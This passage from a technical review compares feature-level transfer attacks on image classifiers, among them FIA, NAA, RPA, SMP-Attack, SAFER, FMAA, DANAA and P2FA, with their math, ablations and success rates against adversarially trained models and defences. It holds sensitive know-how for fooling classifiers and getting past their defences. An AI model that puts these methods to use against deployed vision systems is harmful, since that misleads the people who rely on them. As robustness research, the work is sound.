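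The shortcut isn't needed to save computation either. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had already found an exact route that costs about as much as ordinary integrated gradients. They noticed that $v$ is simply the rate of change of the activation along the path, which one can measure by running the network forwards on neighbouring images. The conductance then becomes a sum of gradient times activation step:

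$$A_j \approx \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}(x_{m/n})\,\big(a_j(x_{m/n}) - a_j(x_{(m-1)/n})\big)$$

This is an approximation only because $n$ is finite. For the second neuron, it gives 0.98 with 30 points, and the true value is 1. The zero-covariance shortcut gives 1.40 from the same 30 gradients.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the assumption helps the attack transfer. They consider a target that shares the surrogate's lower layers but has different upper ones, and argue that if the attribution depends on how the surrogate's two halves interact, the adversarial image will overfit to that interaction. They offer transfer from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 as partial support. But they did not test the attack without the assumption, so NAA's success on that pair can't show that the assumption caused it.

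### The objective

The attacker computes integrated attention once, on the clean image's path, and then keeps it fixed. At each attack step, the current activations give a current attribution for every neuron, $A_j = (a_j(x^{adv}) - a_j(b))\, IA_j$. NAA minimizes a weighted total of these:

$$WA = \sum_{A_j \ge 0} \phi_p(A_j) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{A_j < 0} \phi_n(-A_j)$$

The first sum covers the neurons that support the correct label and the second covers those that oppose it. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the opposing neurons count. The functions $\phi_p$ and $\phi_n$ can favour neurons with large attributions over those with small ones, or the reverse.

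In the default setting, which Zhang and colleagues use for all their main results, $\gamma$ is 1 and both functions return their input unchanged. Subtracting the negative of a negative attribution just adds it back, so the two sums merge:

$$WA = \sum_j IA_j\, a_j(x^{adv}) \;-\; \sum_j IA_j\, a_j(b)$$

The second sum contains only the baseline image and the fixed weights, so it doesn't change when the attacker changes the image. Its gradient is therefore zero, and it has no effect on the attack. The remaining sum is FIA's objective with integrated attention in place of the aggregate gradient.

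For example, a layer might have two neurons with integrated attention 0.5 and −0.3, baseline activations 0.2 and 0.1, and clean activations 2 and 1. NAA's objective then starts at 0.9 − 0.27 = 0.63, and FIA's weighted sum with the same weights starts at 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. If the attacker lowers the first neuron's activation by 1 and raises the second's by 1, the objectives fall to −0.17 and −0.10. Both drop by 0.80, so the gap between them stays at 0.07.

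NAA divides its summed gradients by the number of points instead of by their L2 norm, which makes no difference under MI-FGSM. The attacks really differ only in how they obtain the weights:

| | FIA | NAA |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the image | 30 with random pixels blacked out | 30 at evenly spaced brightness |
| Average brightness of a copy | 70% of the original, or 90% | about 52% of the original |
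| Clean image among the copies | no | yes, as the last point |
| Objective | weighted sum of activations | the same, plus a constant |
| Update rule | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM |

The brightness figures assume a black baseline, so point $m$ on the path is the original image multiplied by $m/n$. If $n$ is 1, the only point is the clean image, and NAA becomes the attack with $\mathcal{L}_2$. FIA and NAA therefore both modify the $\mathcal{L}_2$ attack, but in different ways.

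### Contribution and slope

The activation change drops out of the weights, so the attack uses $IA_j$ alone instead of the full attribution $\Delta a_j \cdot IA_j$. Klas Leino and colleagues had already described $IA_j$ under the name internal influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared it with conductance and two simpler measures on an Inception network, scoring whole filters (channels) instead of single neurons.

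In one test, they switched off important filters one at a time in 100 images and correlated each measure with the resulting drop in the class score. In another, they used each measure to pick a few filters and trained a small classifier on those filters alone. The accuracy below is for ten filters, averaged over four sets of five classes.

| Measure of importance | Correlation with the drop in score | Accuracy with ten filters |
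|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 48.5% |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | 62.2% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 81.6% |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 76.0% |

Internal influence did much worse than conductance on both tests. When the researchers switched off the ten filters with the highest internal influence, the predicted label changed in only 5 of the 100 images. With conductance, switching off 3.7 filters was enough on average to change the label.

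The tests that seem to count against NAA measure something an attacker doesn't need. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which internal influence has the wrong sign. A neuron computes $a = -x$ and the output is $F = a$. At $x = 1$ the output is −1, so the neuron has contributed −1. Conductance gives that value, while internal influence is +1. But an attacker who wants to lower $F$ has to lower $a$, which requires a weight of +1. Using the conductance as the weight would raise both $a$ and $F$. The weight in this kind of attack has to give the slope of the output with respect to the activation, and internal influence is an averaged slope.

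Saturation is probably a real problem in large classifiers, but these tests don't suggest that it ruins most of the scores. Gradient times activation uses only the gradient at the real image, so saturation should hurt it, yet it had the highest correlation of the four. Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the correlation test artificially favours it, because switching off one filter at a time is similar to measuring a gradient. On the classifier test, which doesn't have this flaw, conductance did better, by 5.6 points with ten filters and 11.9 with five. In a small network for handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found almost no difference between the path-based score and the plain gradient multiplied by the activation change, but they caution against generalizing from this.

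### Added noise and the choice of output

Two details affect how close NAA is to FIA in practice. The first is whether NAA adds noise to the image. The algorithm in the paper has no random element, so the same image always gives the same weights. However, Zhang and colleagues write that they implement integrated attention following SmoothGrad, a 2017 method by Daniel Smilkov and colleagues that cleans up attribution maps by averaging gradients over copies of an image with random noise added. In the instructions for their public code, Zhang and colleagues give 30 as the number of copies and credit FIA's code as a source, but don't mention noise.

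If the attack does add noise to each darkened copy, some of its advantage could come from the noise. *DANAA* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a successor, replaces the straight path with a curved one and explicitly adds Gaussian noise at every step. It keeps the zero-covariance assumption.

The second detail is the output $F$. FIA differentiates the true-class logit. Zhang and colleagues refer only to the model's output, but they say it is near zero for a black image, which fits a probability better than a logit. The choice would change the weights because the slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Averaging gradients of the probability would therefore give a copy with $p = 0.5$ about 25 times the weight of one with $p = 0.99$, other things being equal. The average would also include gradients of the other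 classes' logits. The statement that NAA and FIA differ only in their averaging is strictly true only if NAA also uses the logit.

### Success rates against FIA

Zhang and colleagues tested NAA on 1,000 images from the ImageNet validation set, with the usual perturbation budget and step settings. The surrogates were Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-v2-152, a revised version of ResNet-152. Each was also a target for examples made on the other three. The remaining targets were five adversarially trained models from the Inception family, the same types Wang and colleagues used. This selection is narrower than the one in FIA's tests because it leaves out the VGG networks.

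From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, NAA succeeded on 85.0% of images and FIA on 83.2%. To an Inception-v3 that had been through ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples from several models, NAA reached 50.5% and FIA 36.1%. These two pairs are typical. The next table gives averages over the three normally trained targets and over the five adversarially trained ones:

| Surrogate | Normal: MI-FGSM | Normal: FIA | Normal: NAA | Adversarially trained: MI-FGSM | Adversarially trained: FIA | Adversarially trained: NAA |
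|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 37.9% | 78.0% | 81.5% | 16.6% | 39.4% | 51.4% |
| Inception-v4 | 47.4% | 78.2% | 80.8% | 18.2% | 37.4% | 47.8% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 50.9% | 76.6% | 78.3% | 22.9% | 51.9% | 59.2% |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 49.0% | 81.0% | 84.8% | 22.7% | 47.9% | 60.7% |

NAA beats FIA on every pair of different models. Its lead averages 3 points on normally trained targets and almost 11 on adversarially trained ones. On normally trained targets, most of the improvement over MI-FGSM came with FIA, and NAA's change to how the weights are averaged added only a little more.

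FDA, which sorts neurons by their mean activation, does better here than in FIA's tests. With ResNet-v2-152 as the surrogate, it averages 80.6% on the normally trained targets, almost the same as FIA, and beats FIA on two of the three. Good transfer between normally trained models evidently doesn't always require gradient-based weights. On the adversarially trained targets, FDA falls well behind, at 31%.

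The pattern holds when random resizing and patch-wise noise are added to both attacks, with NAA leading by 2 points on normally trained targets and by 12 on adversarially trained ones. The 12-point lead is calculated from twenty success rates. One of them, 87.9% with Inception-v4 as the surrogate, is so far above the others in its row that it may be a misprint. Without that rate and the one it is compared with, the lead is about 11 points.

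Zhang and colleagues also ran the combined attacks from Inception-v3 against seven defences. NAA averaged 57.9%, FIA 52.0% and MI-FGSM 40.1%. NAA gained most over FIA on defences that alter the image before classifying it, such as random resizing and padding (46.8% against 36.4%). It gained 2 points or less on two models with stronger forms of adversarial training and on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image. One of those two models was adversarially trained with PGD, a multi-step attack. All five attacks in the comparison scored between 41.5% and 46.8% on it, so many of its errors probably have little to do with the choice of attack.

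### Does the drop probability explain FIA's lower score?

In the original FIA paper, Wang and colleagues report 43.9% from Inception-v3 to the ensemble adversarially trained Inception-v3, while Zhang and colleagues report 36.1% for FIA on what seems to be the same test. Both groups refer to the same public collection of adversarially trained models. Wang and colleagues used a drop probability of 0.1 for these targets, but Zhang and colleagues don't give their value. If Zhang and colleagues used 0.3, which suits normally trained targets, they would have understated FIA's performance.

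The two image sets differ, but the success rates of MI-FGSM, which has no drop probability, give a rough check on that. These are averages over the five adversarially trained targets:

| Surrogate | Attack | Wang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | MI-FGSM | 15.9% | 16.6% |
| Inception-v3 | FIA | 43.8% | 39.4% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | MI-FGSM | 22.4% | 22.9% |
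| Inception-ResNet-v2 | FIA | 48.1% | 51.9% |

MI-FGSM scores almost the same in both papers, so the images are about equally hard to attack. FIA's scores with Inception-v3 as the source model also agree to within 1.5 points on Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where a drop probability of 0.3 is right. FIA scores lower in Zhang and colleagues' paper only on the adversarially trained targets, as one would expect if they used 0.3 for every target.

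With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, however, FIA does better in Zhang and colleagues' tests than in its own paper, by almost 9 points on one target. A drop probability of 0.3 could explain this too, but only if heavier masking helps with that surrogate. That is possible, since Wang and colleagues tuned the setting on Inception-v3 alone. The drop probability could therefore plausibly explain both gaps, but nobody has confirmed this by running FIA at both values on the same images.

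NAA still beats the better of the two FIA averages for each surrogate, by 7.6 points with Inception-v3 and 7.4 with Inception-ResNet-v2. In the single comparison of 50.5% against 36.1%, its lead shrinks from 14.4 points to 6.6. NAA also has a practical advantage, because it reached these scores with one setting for all targets, while FIA's best drop probability depends on the target.

### Layers, path steps and the shape of the objective

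Zhang and colleagues varied four parts of the attack with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. Attacks on deep layers fooled the surrogate most often, but attacks on middle layers transferred best, as with FIA. NAA's main tests use the same layers as FIA for the two Inception surrogates that both papers use.

Transfer improved as the number of points on the path increased, and NAA uses 30 as a compromise between transfer and computing time. It therefore needs as many gradients as FIA. The improvement is consistent with the saturation argument, because more points sample the unsaturated part of the path more finely. It is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that averaging more gradients makes the weights less noisy, whatever the copies of the image look like.

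In tests of the general form of the objective, success rose as $\gamma$ increased towards 1 and fell beyond it, so counting supporting and opposing neurons equally worked best. This makes sense if the weights are reasonable estimates of slope, because the objective then estimates the change in the model's output when $\gamma = 1$, and any other value distorts that estimate.

Zhang and colleagues tried different combinations of the logarithm, square root, identity, square and exponential for the functions $\phi_p$ and $\phi_n$. A curved function multiplies a neuron's effective weight, $IA_j$, by the function's slope at the neuron's current attribution. For the square, this slope is four times as large at an attribution of 4 as at an attribution of 1, while for the logarithm it is a quarter as large. The baseline activation then matters again because it helps determine each attribution. No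 combination beat using the identity for both groups of neurons, on either normally trained or adversarially trained targets.

Zhang and colleagues write that minimizing $WA$ works better in practice than minimizing the plain sum of attributions. In their own ablations, however, the best setting they found for $WA$ makes it equal to that sum.

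## Later ways of computing the weights

FIA and NAA minimize the same weighted sum of one layer's activations, and both compute the weights from 30 altered copies of the clean image. Most later attacks keep that sum but compute the weights differently. They alter the copies in other ways, recompute the weights during the attack, follow a different path through image space, or use more than one layer. Unless stated otherwise, the results below use the usual perturbation budget and ten attack steps.

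### Masking patches of several sizes

*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Random Patch* (Yaoyuan Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2022) kept FIA's procedure but changed its masks. Its Random Patch Attack (RPA) starts with a mask filled with 1s and divides it into square patches $n$ pixels wide. It selects each patch with probability $p_m$ and replaces the values inside with random numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker computes the weights with FIA's formula from 60 masks, 15 for each patch width of 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels. At $p_m = 0.3$, RPA alters the same share of the image as FIA but dims the pixels instead of blacking them out, so the image keeps an average of 85% of its original brightness instead of 70%.

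The argument for masking patches rather than scattered single pixels is that neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually alike, so the surrogate can still pick up model-specific details from the pixels around a missing one. Scattered missing pixels also add speckle, which disturbs the gradients of object features.

For example, suppose a feature depends on the average brightness of a 7 by 7 block. FIA's masks lower that average to about 70% of its original value, with a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so the feature responds similarly to every mask. If one of RPA's 7-pixel patches lines up with the block, the block keeps its full brightness under 70% of those masks and drops to about half under the rest. The feature's gradient is then more likely to change between masks, and unstable gradients are more likely to cancel when averaged. Yaoyuan Zhang and colleagues recommend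 widths below 10, so that the patches disturb details without hiding the object. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, using all four widths together worked better than any smaller set they tried.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, RPA fooled Inception-v4 on 85.7% of images, and FIA did so on 83.5%. Over five normally trained targets, the averages were 77.2% and 73.7%. RPA used twice as many masks as FIA in this comparison, but the extra masks don't explain most of its lead with that surrogate. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) later compared the two attacks with 30 masks each, and RPA still led by 3.2 points over four normally trained targets. The extra masks might explain most of RPA's lead with VGG-16 as the surrogate, since it led by 1.7 points in its own paper but was level with FIA when both used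 30 masks.

### Patches that follow colour boundaries

RPA's square patches cut across the edges of objects. SMP-Attack (Yang, Liu and Ming, 2025) instead uses superpixels, which are irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. It makes them with SLIC, a standard clustering method. SLIC spreads patch centres over the image, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps. According to the paper's supplement, 4 to 10 rounds are enough.

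"Nearest" takes account of both position and colour. The usual SLIC distance between a pixel $i$ and a centre $p$ has the form

$$D(i, p) = \frac{\|s_i - s_p\|^2}{d^2} + \frac{\|q_i - q_p\|^2}{c^2}$$

where $s$ is position and $q$ is colour. The parameter $d$ controls the size of the patches. A smaller $c$ makes colour count for more, so the patches become less regular.

Suppose $d = 5$ and a pixel could join either of two patches. The first patch's centre is 1 pixel away and differs in colour by 40 units, while the second's is 5 pixels away and has the same colour as the pixel. At $c = 20$, the combined distances are 4.04 and 1, so the pixel joins the second patch. At $c = 100$, they are 0.20 and 1, so it joins the first. SMP-Attack varies both parameters between copies, with $d$ from 1 to 5 and $c$ from about 20 to 100, so the patches differ in shape as well as size.

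The supplement presents RPA and FIA as special cases. As $c$ grows without limit, colour stops affecting the patches and they become regular, as in RPA. Setting $d$ to zero makes every pixel its own patch, as in FIA. The proof covers only the shape of the patches and the choice of layers, not the values of masked pixels, which FIA sets to zero and RPA sets to random values.

Yang and colleagues describe the patches as "semantics-aware" and argue that they preserve an object's edges, textures and colours while removing inessential detail. But SLIC groups pixels only by colour and position, so a patch can follow the edge of a shadow as easily as the outline of an object. At these settings the patches are only a few pixels across, much smaller than most parts of an object. They don't identify objects, but they do adapt to local detail, which may be enough to improve the averaging.

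With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SMP-Attack fooled Inception-v4 on 90.7% of images, compared with 88.0% for RPA and 82.4% for FIA. Some of this gain comes from a separate opening step at a shallow layer. Other tests, with VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet-v2 as surrogates, changed only the patches. In those tests, patches that varied in both size and shape worked better than single pixels, squares, and irregular patches that varied in only size or only shape.

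### Mixing image blocks and frequencies

Luo and colleagues' attack, SAFER, alters both the low and high frequencies of the copies. They argue that masking and darkening mainly change an image's semantic content, which is concentrated in the low frequencies, the broad and smooth variations in brightness. Convolutional networks also rely on high frequencies, which carry edges and texture.

It makes each of its 30 copies in two stages. The first, BlockMix, divides the image into 25 blocks and replaces each with a block from an image of another class with probability 0.1, so it replaces two or three blocks on average. The second, Self-Mix, applies the discrete cosine transform $\mathcal{D}$, which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies. It then rotates a copy of this frequency array by a random angle $\beta$ of up to 45 degrees either way, adds the rotated copy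 at strength $\mu = 0.4$, and transforms the result back:

$$\text{Self-Mix}(x) = \mathcal{D}^{-1}\big[\mathcal{D}(x) + \mu\, \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}(x), \beta)\big] = x + \mu\, \mathcal{D}^{-1}\big[\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}(x), \beta)\big]$$

The second form follows because the transform is linear. Self-Mix therefore adds noise made from the image's own frequencies in the wrong places. The attacker averages the gradients over the copies and runs the rest of the attack as in FIA.

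To support their argument, Luo and colleagues added random noise to a square at the high-frequency corner of the array and used the resulting copies to compute FIA-style weights. They tried squares with sides of 40, 140 and 240 in the 299-by-299 array, and transfer from Inception-v3 improved as the square grew. But the largest square covers 64% of the array and the smallest only 2%, so the amount of noise grew along with the range of frequencies. Without a test that adds the same amount of noise to the low frequencies, the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from using high frequencies or just from adding more noise.

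FIA's masks already disturb high frequencies, because blacking out scattered pixels is equivalent to dimming the whole image and adding pixel-by-pixel noise, which is spread across all frequencies. The aim and the method are also in some tension, because averaging gives the most weight to features whose gradients stay stable. Disturbing texture should therefore reduce the weight of any texture feature that the disturbance destroys.

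The ablation with Inception-v3 as the surrogate helps to separate the two stages. The next table sets its averages beside those of FIA and NAA from the same paper, for four normally trained targets and three models that had been through ensemble adversarial training:

| Copies used for the weights | Normally trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel masks (FIA) | 77% | 37% |
| Darkened copies (NAA) | 77% | 43% |
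| BlockMix alone | 65% | 27% |
| Self-Mix alone | 75% | 42% |
| BlockMix and Self-Mix (SAFER) | 82% | 45% |

Replacing blocks alone does much worse than FIA's pixel masks. Self-Mix alone is slightly worse than FIA on normally trained targets and better on adversarially trained ones. The two stages beat NAA only when used together, so the benefit seems to come from combining two very different kinds of disturbance. On the single pair from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, SAFER had a success rate of 87.2% and NAA 82.9%, with 30 copies each.

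### Recomputing the weights at every step

All the attacks so far compute a layer's weights once and keep them. He, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack* that the image changes at every step, so weights from the clean image may no longer describe how the surrogate uses its features.

Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several activations, gives a simple example. Suppose the logit is $\max(a_1, a_2)$ and the clean activations are 5 and 4. The gradient is (1, 0), so an attacker with fixed weights lowers only the first neuron. After four reductions of 1, the activations are 1 and 4 and the logit is 4. Only the first reduction lowers the logit, because the second activation is still 4. An attacker who recomputes the gradient switches to the second neuron once it is larger, and can reach activations of 2 and 3 and a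 logit of 3 with the same four reductions.

Averaging over masks partly protects FIA from this problem. Some masks weaken the first neuron more than the second, so the second dominates and gets some weight. But masks with a fixed drop probability don't reproduce the particular changes that an attack makes.

He and colleagues' Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack (FMAA) averages gradients over 30 masked copies of the current adversarial image at every step, then adds the result to the weights from earlier steps:

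$$G_t = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30} \frac{\partial\, l(x^{adv}_t \odot M_i, y)}{\partial f_k(x^{adv}_t \odot M_i)}, \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \lambda\, \beta_t + \frac{G_t}{\|G_t\|_1}$$

The attacker takes one MI-FGSM step to lower $\sum \beta_{t+1} \odot f_k(x^{adv})$ and repeats the process. The attack therefore keeps two running totals, one for the weights and the usual one for the pixel gradients. The masks drop 40% of the pixels at the first step and 10% after that, because a high drop probability followed by a low one worked well in tests.

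The formula above uses the logit, as FIA does. He and colleagues write the training loss instead, as do Luo and colleagues in their pseudocode. Both attacks minimize the weighted sum, but with loss gradients this would push the image towards the correct label. The attacks work as described only with the logit, or with the sign of the loss reversed.

FMAA beat FIA by a wide margin in He and colleagues' tests. These are success rates on Inception-v4:

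| Surrogate | FIA | FMAA |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 80.2% | 90.7% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 77.7% | 87.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 83.2% | 88.9% |
| VGG-16 | 96.7% | 98.4% |

FMAA attacks an earlier layer of Inception-v3 than FIA did in its original tests, but it uses the same layers as FIA on the other three surrogates. With one of those three, Inception-ResNet-v2, it still gains almost 10 points, so the choice of layer doesn't account for the general improvement.

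The difference in computation between FMAA and FIA is more serious. FMAA computes 310 gradients, 300 for its weights and 10 for the attack, while FIA computes 40. He et al. did not run FIA with 300 masks. More masks of the clean image probably wouldn't close the gap in success rate, since RPA's success rate levelled off at about 60 masks and sometimes fell with more. Gradients taken at ten different images seem to add information that extra masks of one image don't.

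Up-to-date weights may not explain FMAA's advantage. The attack works best with $\lambda$ between 1.0 and 1.5, and He and colleagues chose 1.1. A value above 1 makes old gradients count for more than new ones. By the tenth step, the gradient from the clean image has $1.1^9 \approx 2.4$ times the influence of the latest one. If stale weights were the main problem, values well below 1 should do best, because they favour recent gradients. But in the tests, success rose as $\lambda$ increased from 0, where the attack uses only the latest gradients. FMAA's advantage therefore probably comes more from averaging gradients over the whole attack than from keeping the weights up to date.

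### A path that starts at the image

NAA averages gradients along a straight line from a black image to the real one. In DANAA, Jin and colleagues replace this line with a path that starts at the real image and follows the surrogate's own gradients. Each step moves the pixels by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction of the gradient's sign and adds Gaussian noise $\xi_t$:

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x^t + \eta\, \mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{\partial F(x^t)}{\partial x^t}\Big) + \xi_t\Big\}, \qquad \gamma_j = \sum_t \frac{\partial F(x^t)}{\partial a_j}$$

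The sums $\gamma_j$ are the weights. Jin and colleagues call $F$ the network's output, but both the path and the later attack steps move in the direction that increases $F$. The method therefore works as an attack only if $F$ is something the attacker wants to increase, such as the loss. This reading also fits their statement that the attributions add up to roughly $F$ at the end of the path. Attributions along any path add up to the change in $F$, which is close to its final value if $F$ is the loss and starts near zero, as it does when the surrogate classifies the clean image confidently.

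According to the DANAA paper, an adversarial path gives a more accurate estimate of each neuron's importance for an attack. The straight path passes through dark images that the attacker will never submit. DANAA's path, at least as the algorithm is written, stays within the perturbation budget of the clean image and moves towards images that are harder for the surrogate to classify. Its gradients therefore come from the region where the attack takes place. DANAA achieves something similar to FMAA, but the attacker explores the region and fixes the weights before the attack begins.

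DANAA, like NAA, assumes that the upper and lower gradients are uncorrelated, but its new path makes this assumption less plausible. When the output responds strongly to a neuron, the signed step tends to change that neuron's activation more, so the two quantities should often rise together. This weakens DANAA as an attribution method but does little harm to the attack because, as in NAA, the weights depend only on $\gamma_j$ and not on the change in activation.

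The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, so in a single pixel it is typically a hundred times larger than the signed step of 0.0025. But an Inception-v3 input has about 268,000 values, and independent noise mostly cancels along any one direction, while the signed changes add up. Before clipping, each signed step moves the image about five times as far in its own direction as the noise typically does.

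Jin and colleagues tried four sizes for the signed step, from 0.00025 to 0.25, and 0.0025 worked best on nearly all targets. At the smallest size the path is close to pure noise, so the better results at 0.0025 suggest that following the gradient helps. They did not report a test without the signed step, which would have measured how much of the benefit comes from noise alone.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the target, DANAA succeeded on 86.8% of images and NAA on 83.0%. Over five adversarially trained targets with the same surrogate, DANAA averaged 55.6% and NAA 49.4%. DANAA takes 15 attack steps of 1.07 instead of 10 steps of 1.6. Its advantage also depends on the surrogate. For attacks from ResNet-50 on Inception-v4, the supplement to *SMP-Attack* gives success rates of 69.9% for DANAA and 75.9% for NAA.

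In Jin and colleagues' tests, adding more noise generally improved success on normally trained targets, but less noise worked better on adversarially trained ones. The same pattern appears in FIA's drop probability, RPA's patch probability and SAFER's mixing strength, so all four ways of altering the image involve a compromise between the two kinds of target. None of the papers establishes why smaller changes work better on adversarially trained targets.

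### Using more than one layer

FIA and NAA attack a single middle layer, which the attacker must choose for each surrogate. MFAA computes its weights from several layers, passing gradients from deeper layers to shallower ones.

An ordinary gradient at a middle layer $k$ already passes through the deeper layers on its way back from the output. The chain rule shows what an attacker could change. In its simplest form, the idea is to average the gradient at a deeper layer $m$ first, and then carry the average back:

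$$\tilde\Delta_k = \left(\frac{\partial f_m(x)}{\partial f_k(x)}\right)^{\!\top} \bar\Delta_m$$

FIA would instead carry each masked copy's gradient all the way to layer $k$ and average there. The two results differ because both factors vary from mask to mask. Averaging at the deeper layer removes some fluctuation before it spreads to the many neurons below, but it also relies more on a deep layer, where features are more specific to the surrogate.

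In the supplement's tests with Inception-v4 as the target, MFAA beat FIA by 85.4% to 82.4% when the surrogate was ResNet-50 and by 97.6% to 95.7% when it was VGG-19. On the same target, SMP-Attack was well ahead of MFAA with ResNet-50 and slightly behind it with VGG-19.

In SMP-Attack, the attacker takes the first step with weights for a shallow layer, usually the network's first, and the other nine with weights for a middle layer. Yang and colleagues argue that shallow layers contain generic patterns that many networks share, and that an early step there moves the attack in a better direction. The first step continues to influence later ones because MI-FGSM with $\mu = 1$ keeps the first gradient in its running total without decay.

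Transfer fell when the attack took two shallow-layer steps instead of one, and when deep-layer steps replaced middle-layer ones. Optimizing the shallow and middle layers in sequence worked better than optimizing them together or alternating between them. In attacks of 20 or 30 steps, five shallow steps worked better than 15 or 25.

The shallow opening step also works without superpixels. Yang and colleagues added it to FIA, RPA and NAA, and the attacks succeeded more often against a range of convolutional and transformer-based targets, with both VGG-16 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. These methods can therefore make up some of SMP-Attack's lead by adding the step.

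Using two layers requires computing two sets of weights, which roughly doubles the running time. The average time per image rose from 5.15 to 11.25 seconds for SMP-Attack and from 2.74 to 4.97 seconds for FIA. Two-stage SMP-Attack takes about four times as long as ordinary FIA.

The table below compares how much computation the methods need. The last column gives the total number of gradient computations for the weights and the attack steps. $M$ is the number of altered copies in each stage of SMP-Attack, and $n$ is the number of points on DANAA's path.

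| Method | Gradients averaged over | When | Layers | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIA | Copies with random pixels blacked out | Once, before the attack | One middle layer | 30 + 10 |
| NAA | Copies from almost black to full brightness | Once, before the attack | One middle layer | 30 + 10 |
| RPA | Copies with random square patches dimmed | Once, before the attack | One middle layer | 60 + 10 |
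| SMP-Attack | Copies with irregular patches masked | Once for each of two stages | One shallow layer, then one middle layer | 2$M$ + 10 |
| SAFER | Copies with mixed blocks and frequencies | Once, before the attack | One middle layer | 30 + 10 |
| FMAA | Masked copies of the current image, plus earlier averages | At every step | One middle layer | 300 + 10 |
| DANAA | Points on a noisy adversarial path | Once, before the attack | One middle layer | $n$ + 15 |

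## Other objectives built on the weights

The variants so far keep FIA's weighted sum of activations and are meant to improve the weights. Other attacks use the weights differently.

### Weights from a partly finished attack

*Improving the transferability of adversarial examples through black-box feature attacks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA), which changes both the weights and the loss. According to the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, BFA computes its weights on images taken partway through a basic iterative attack. The aim is to suppress "white-box" features, which matter mainly to the surrogate, and to strengthen the influence of "black-box" features, which transfer.

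The max-pooling example from FMAA suggests why partly attacked images might help. Once an attack has weakened the stronger of the two features, the gradient switches to the other one, which had no weight on the clean image. Partly attacked images therefore reveal features that the surrogate uses only when stronger ones are weakened, and another model may rely mainly on those features. But they could be just as specific to the surrogate as the features they replace.

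BFA also modifies FIA's loss to separate positive factors from negative ones. The simplest loss of this kind, with $w_j$ for the weight of neuron $j$ and $a_j$ for its activation, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j\, a_j(x^{adv}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{w_j < 0} |w_j|\, a_j(x^{adv})$$

The attacker minimizes this loss. At $\lambda = 1$ it equals FIA's loss, so separating the two groups changes the attack only if the attacker then treats them differently, by changing $\lambda$ or applying a nonlinear function. Zhang and colleagues tried both in NAA and found that equal weights and linear functions worked best.

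BFA has the highest average, about 71%, among the benchmark's untargeted attacks with modified objectives. The benchmark attributes this to separating positive and negative factors, but it tests only the complete attack. Given NAA's results, the new weights are at least as likely a cause.

### Moving the features before the pixels

In the same comparison, the method that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA)* came second at 69%. They argue that earlier feature attacks amount to a single step in feature space, however many they take in pixel space.

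The argument is easiest to see in FIA. Its weights $w$ stay fixed, so the target direction in feature space is the same in all ten steps, and only the gradient of the features with respect to the pixels varies. The argument doesn't apply to FMAA, whose weights change during the attack.

P2FA has two stages. The attacker first perturbs the feature map itself several times, guided by feature importance, and then searches for pixels that reproduce the perturbed features. In a simple form, with $z$ for the feature map and $\eta$ for the step size, the stages are

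$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\, w(z_t), \qquad \min_{x^{adv}} \|f_k(x^{adv}) - z_T\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The first stage starts from the clean features, $z_0 = f_k(x)$, and takes $T$ steps. If $w$ stayed constant, $T$ steps of size $\eta$ would end in the same place as one step of size $T\eta$. Multiple steps therefore help only if the direction changes between them, for example because the attacker recomputes the importance of the features after moving them. This takes little compute, since a gradient at layer $k$ needs only the layers above it.

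A step in feature space can also move each neuron separately, which a step in pixel space can't. One pixel usually affects many neurons, so a change that weakens a supporting neuron may weaken an opposing one too. Suppose changes of $p$ and $q$ in two pixels alter two activations by $3p + q$ and $2p + q$, and the weights are 1 and −1. The weighted sum changes by $p$ alone. If each pixel can change by at most 1, an attacker who minimizes the sum lowers the first pixel by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

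An attacker working in feature space might instead aim to lower the first activation by 1 and raise the second by 1. No pair of pixel changes within the budget achieves that. The closest match by squared distance is $p = -0.46$ and $q = 1$.

| | Change in first activation | Change in second activation | Surrogate: first minus second | Another model: first minus twice the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
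| Minimize the weighted sum | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Match the chosen features | −0.38 | +0.08 | −0.46 | −0.54 |

The first method damages the surrogate more, but it helps the other model recognize the image, because that model relies more on the opposing feature. The second method damages the surrogate less, but it damages both models to some extent. If the other model weighted the two features exactly as the surrogate does, the first method would work better. Feature matching is therefore safer when the models share features but may weight them differently.

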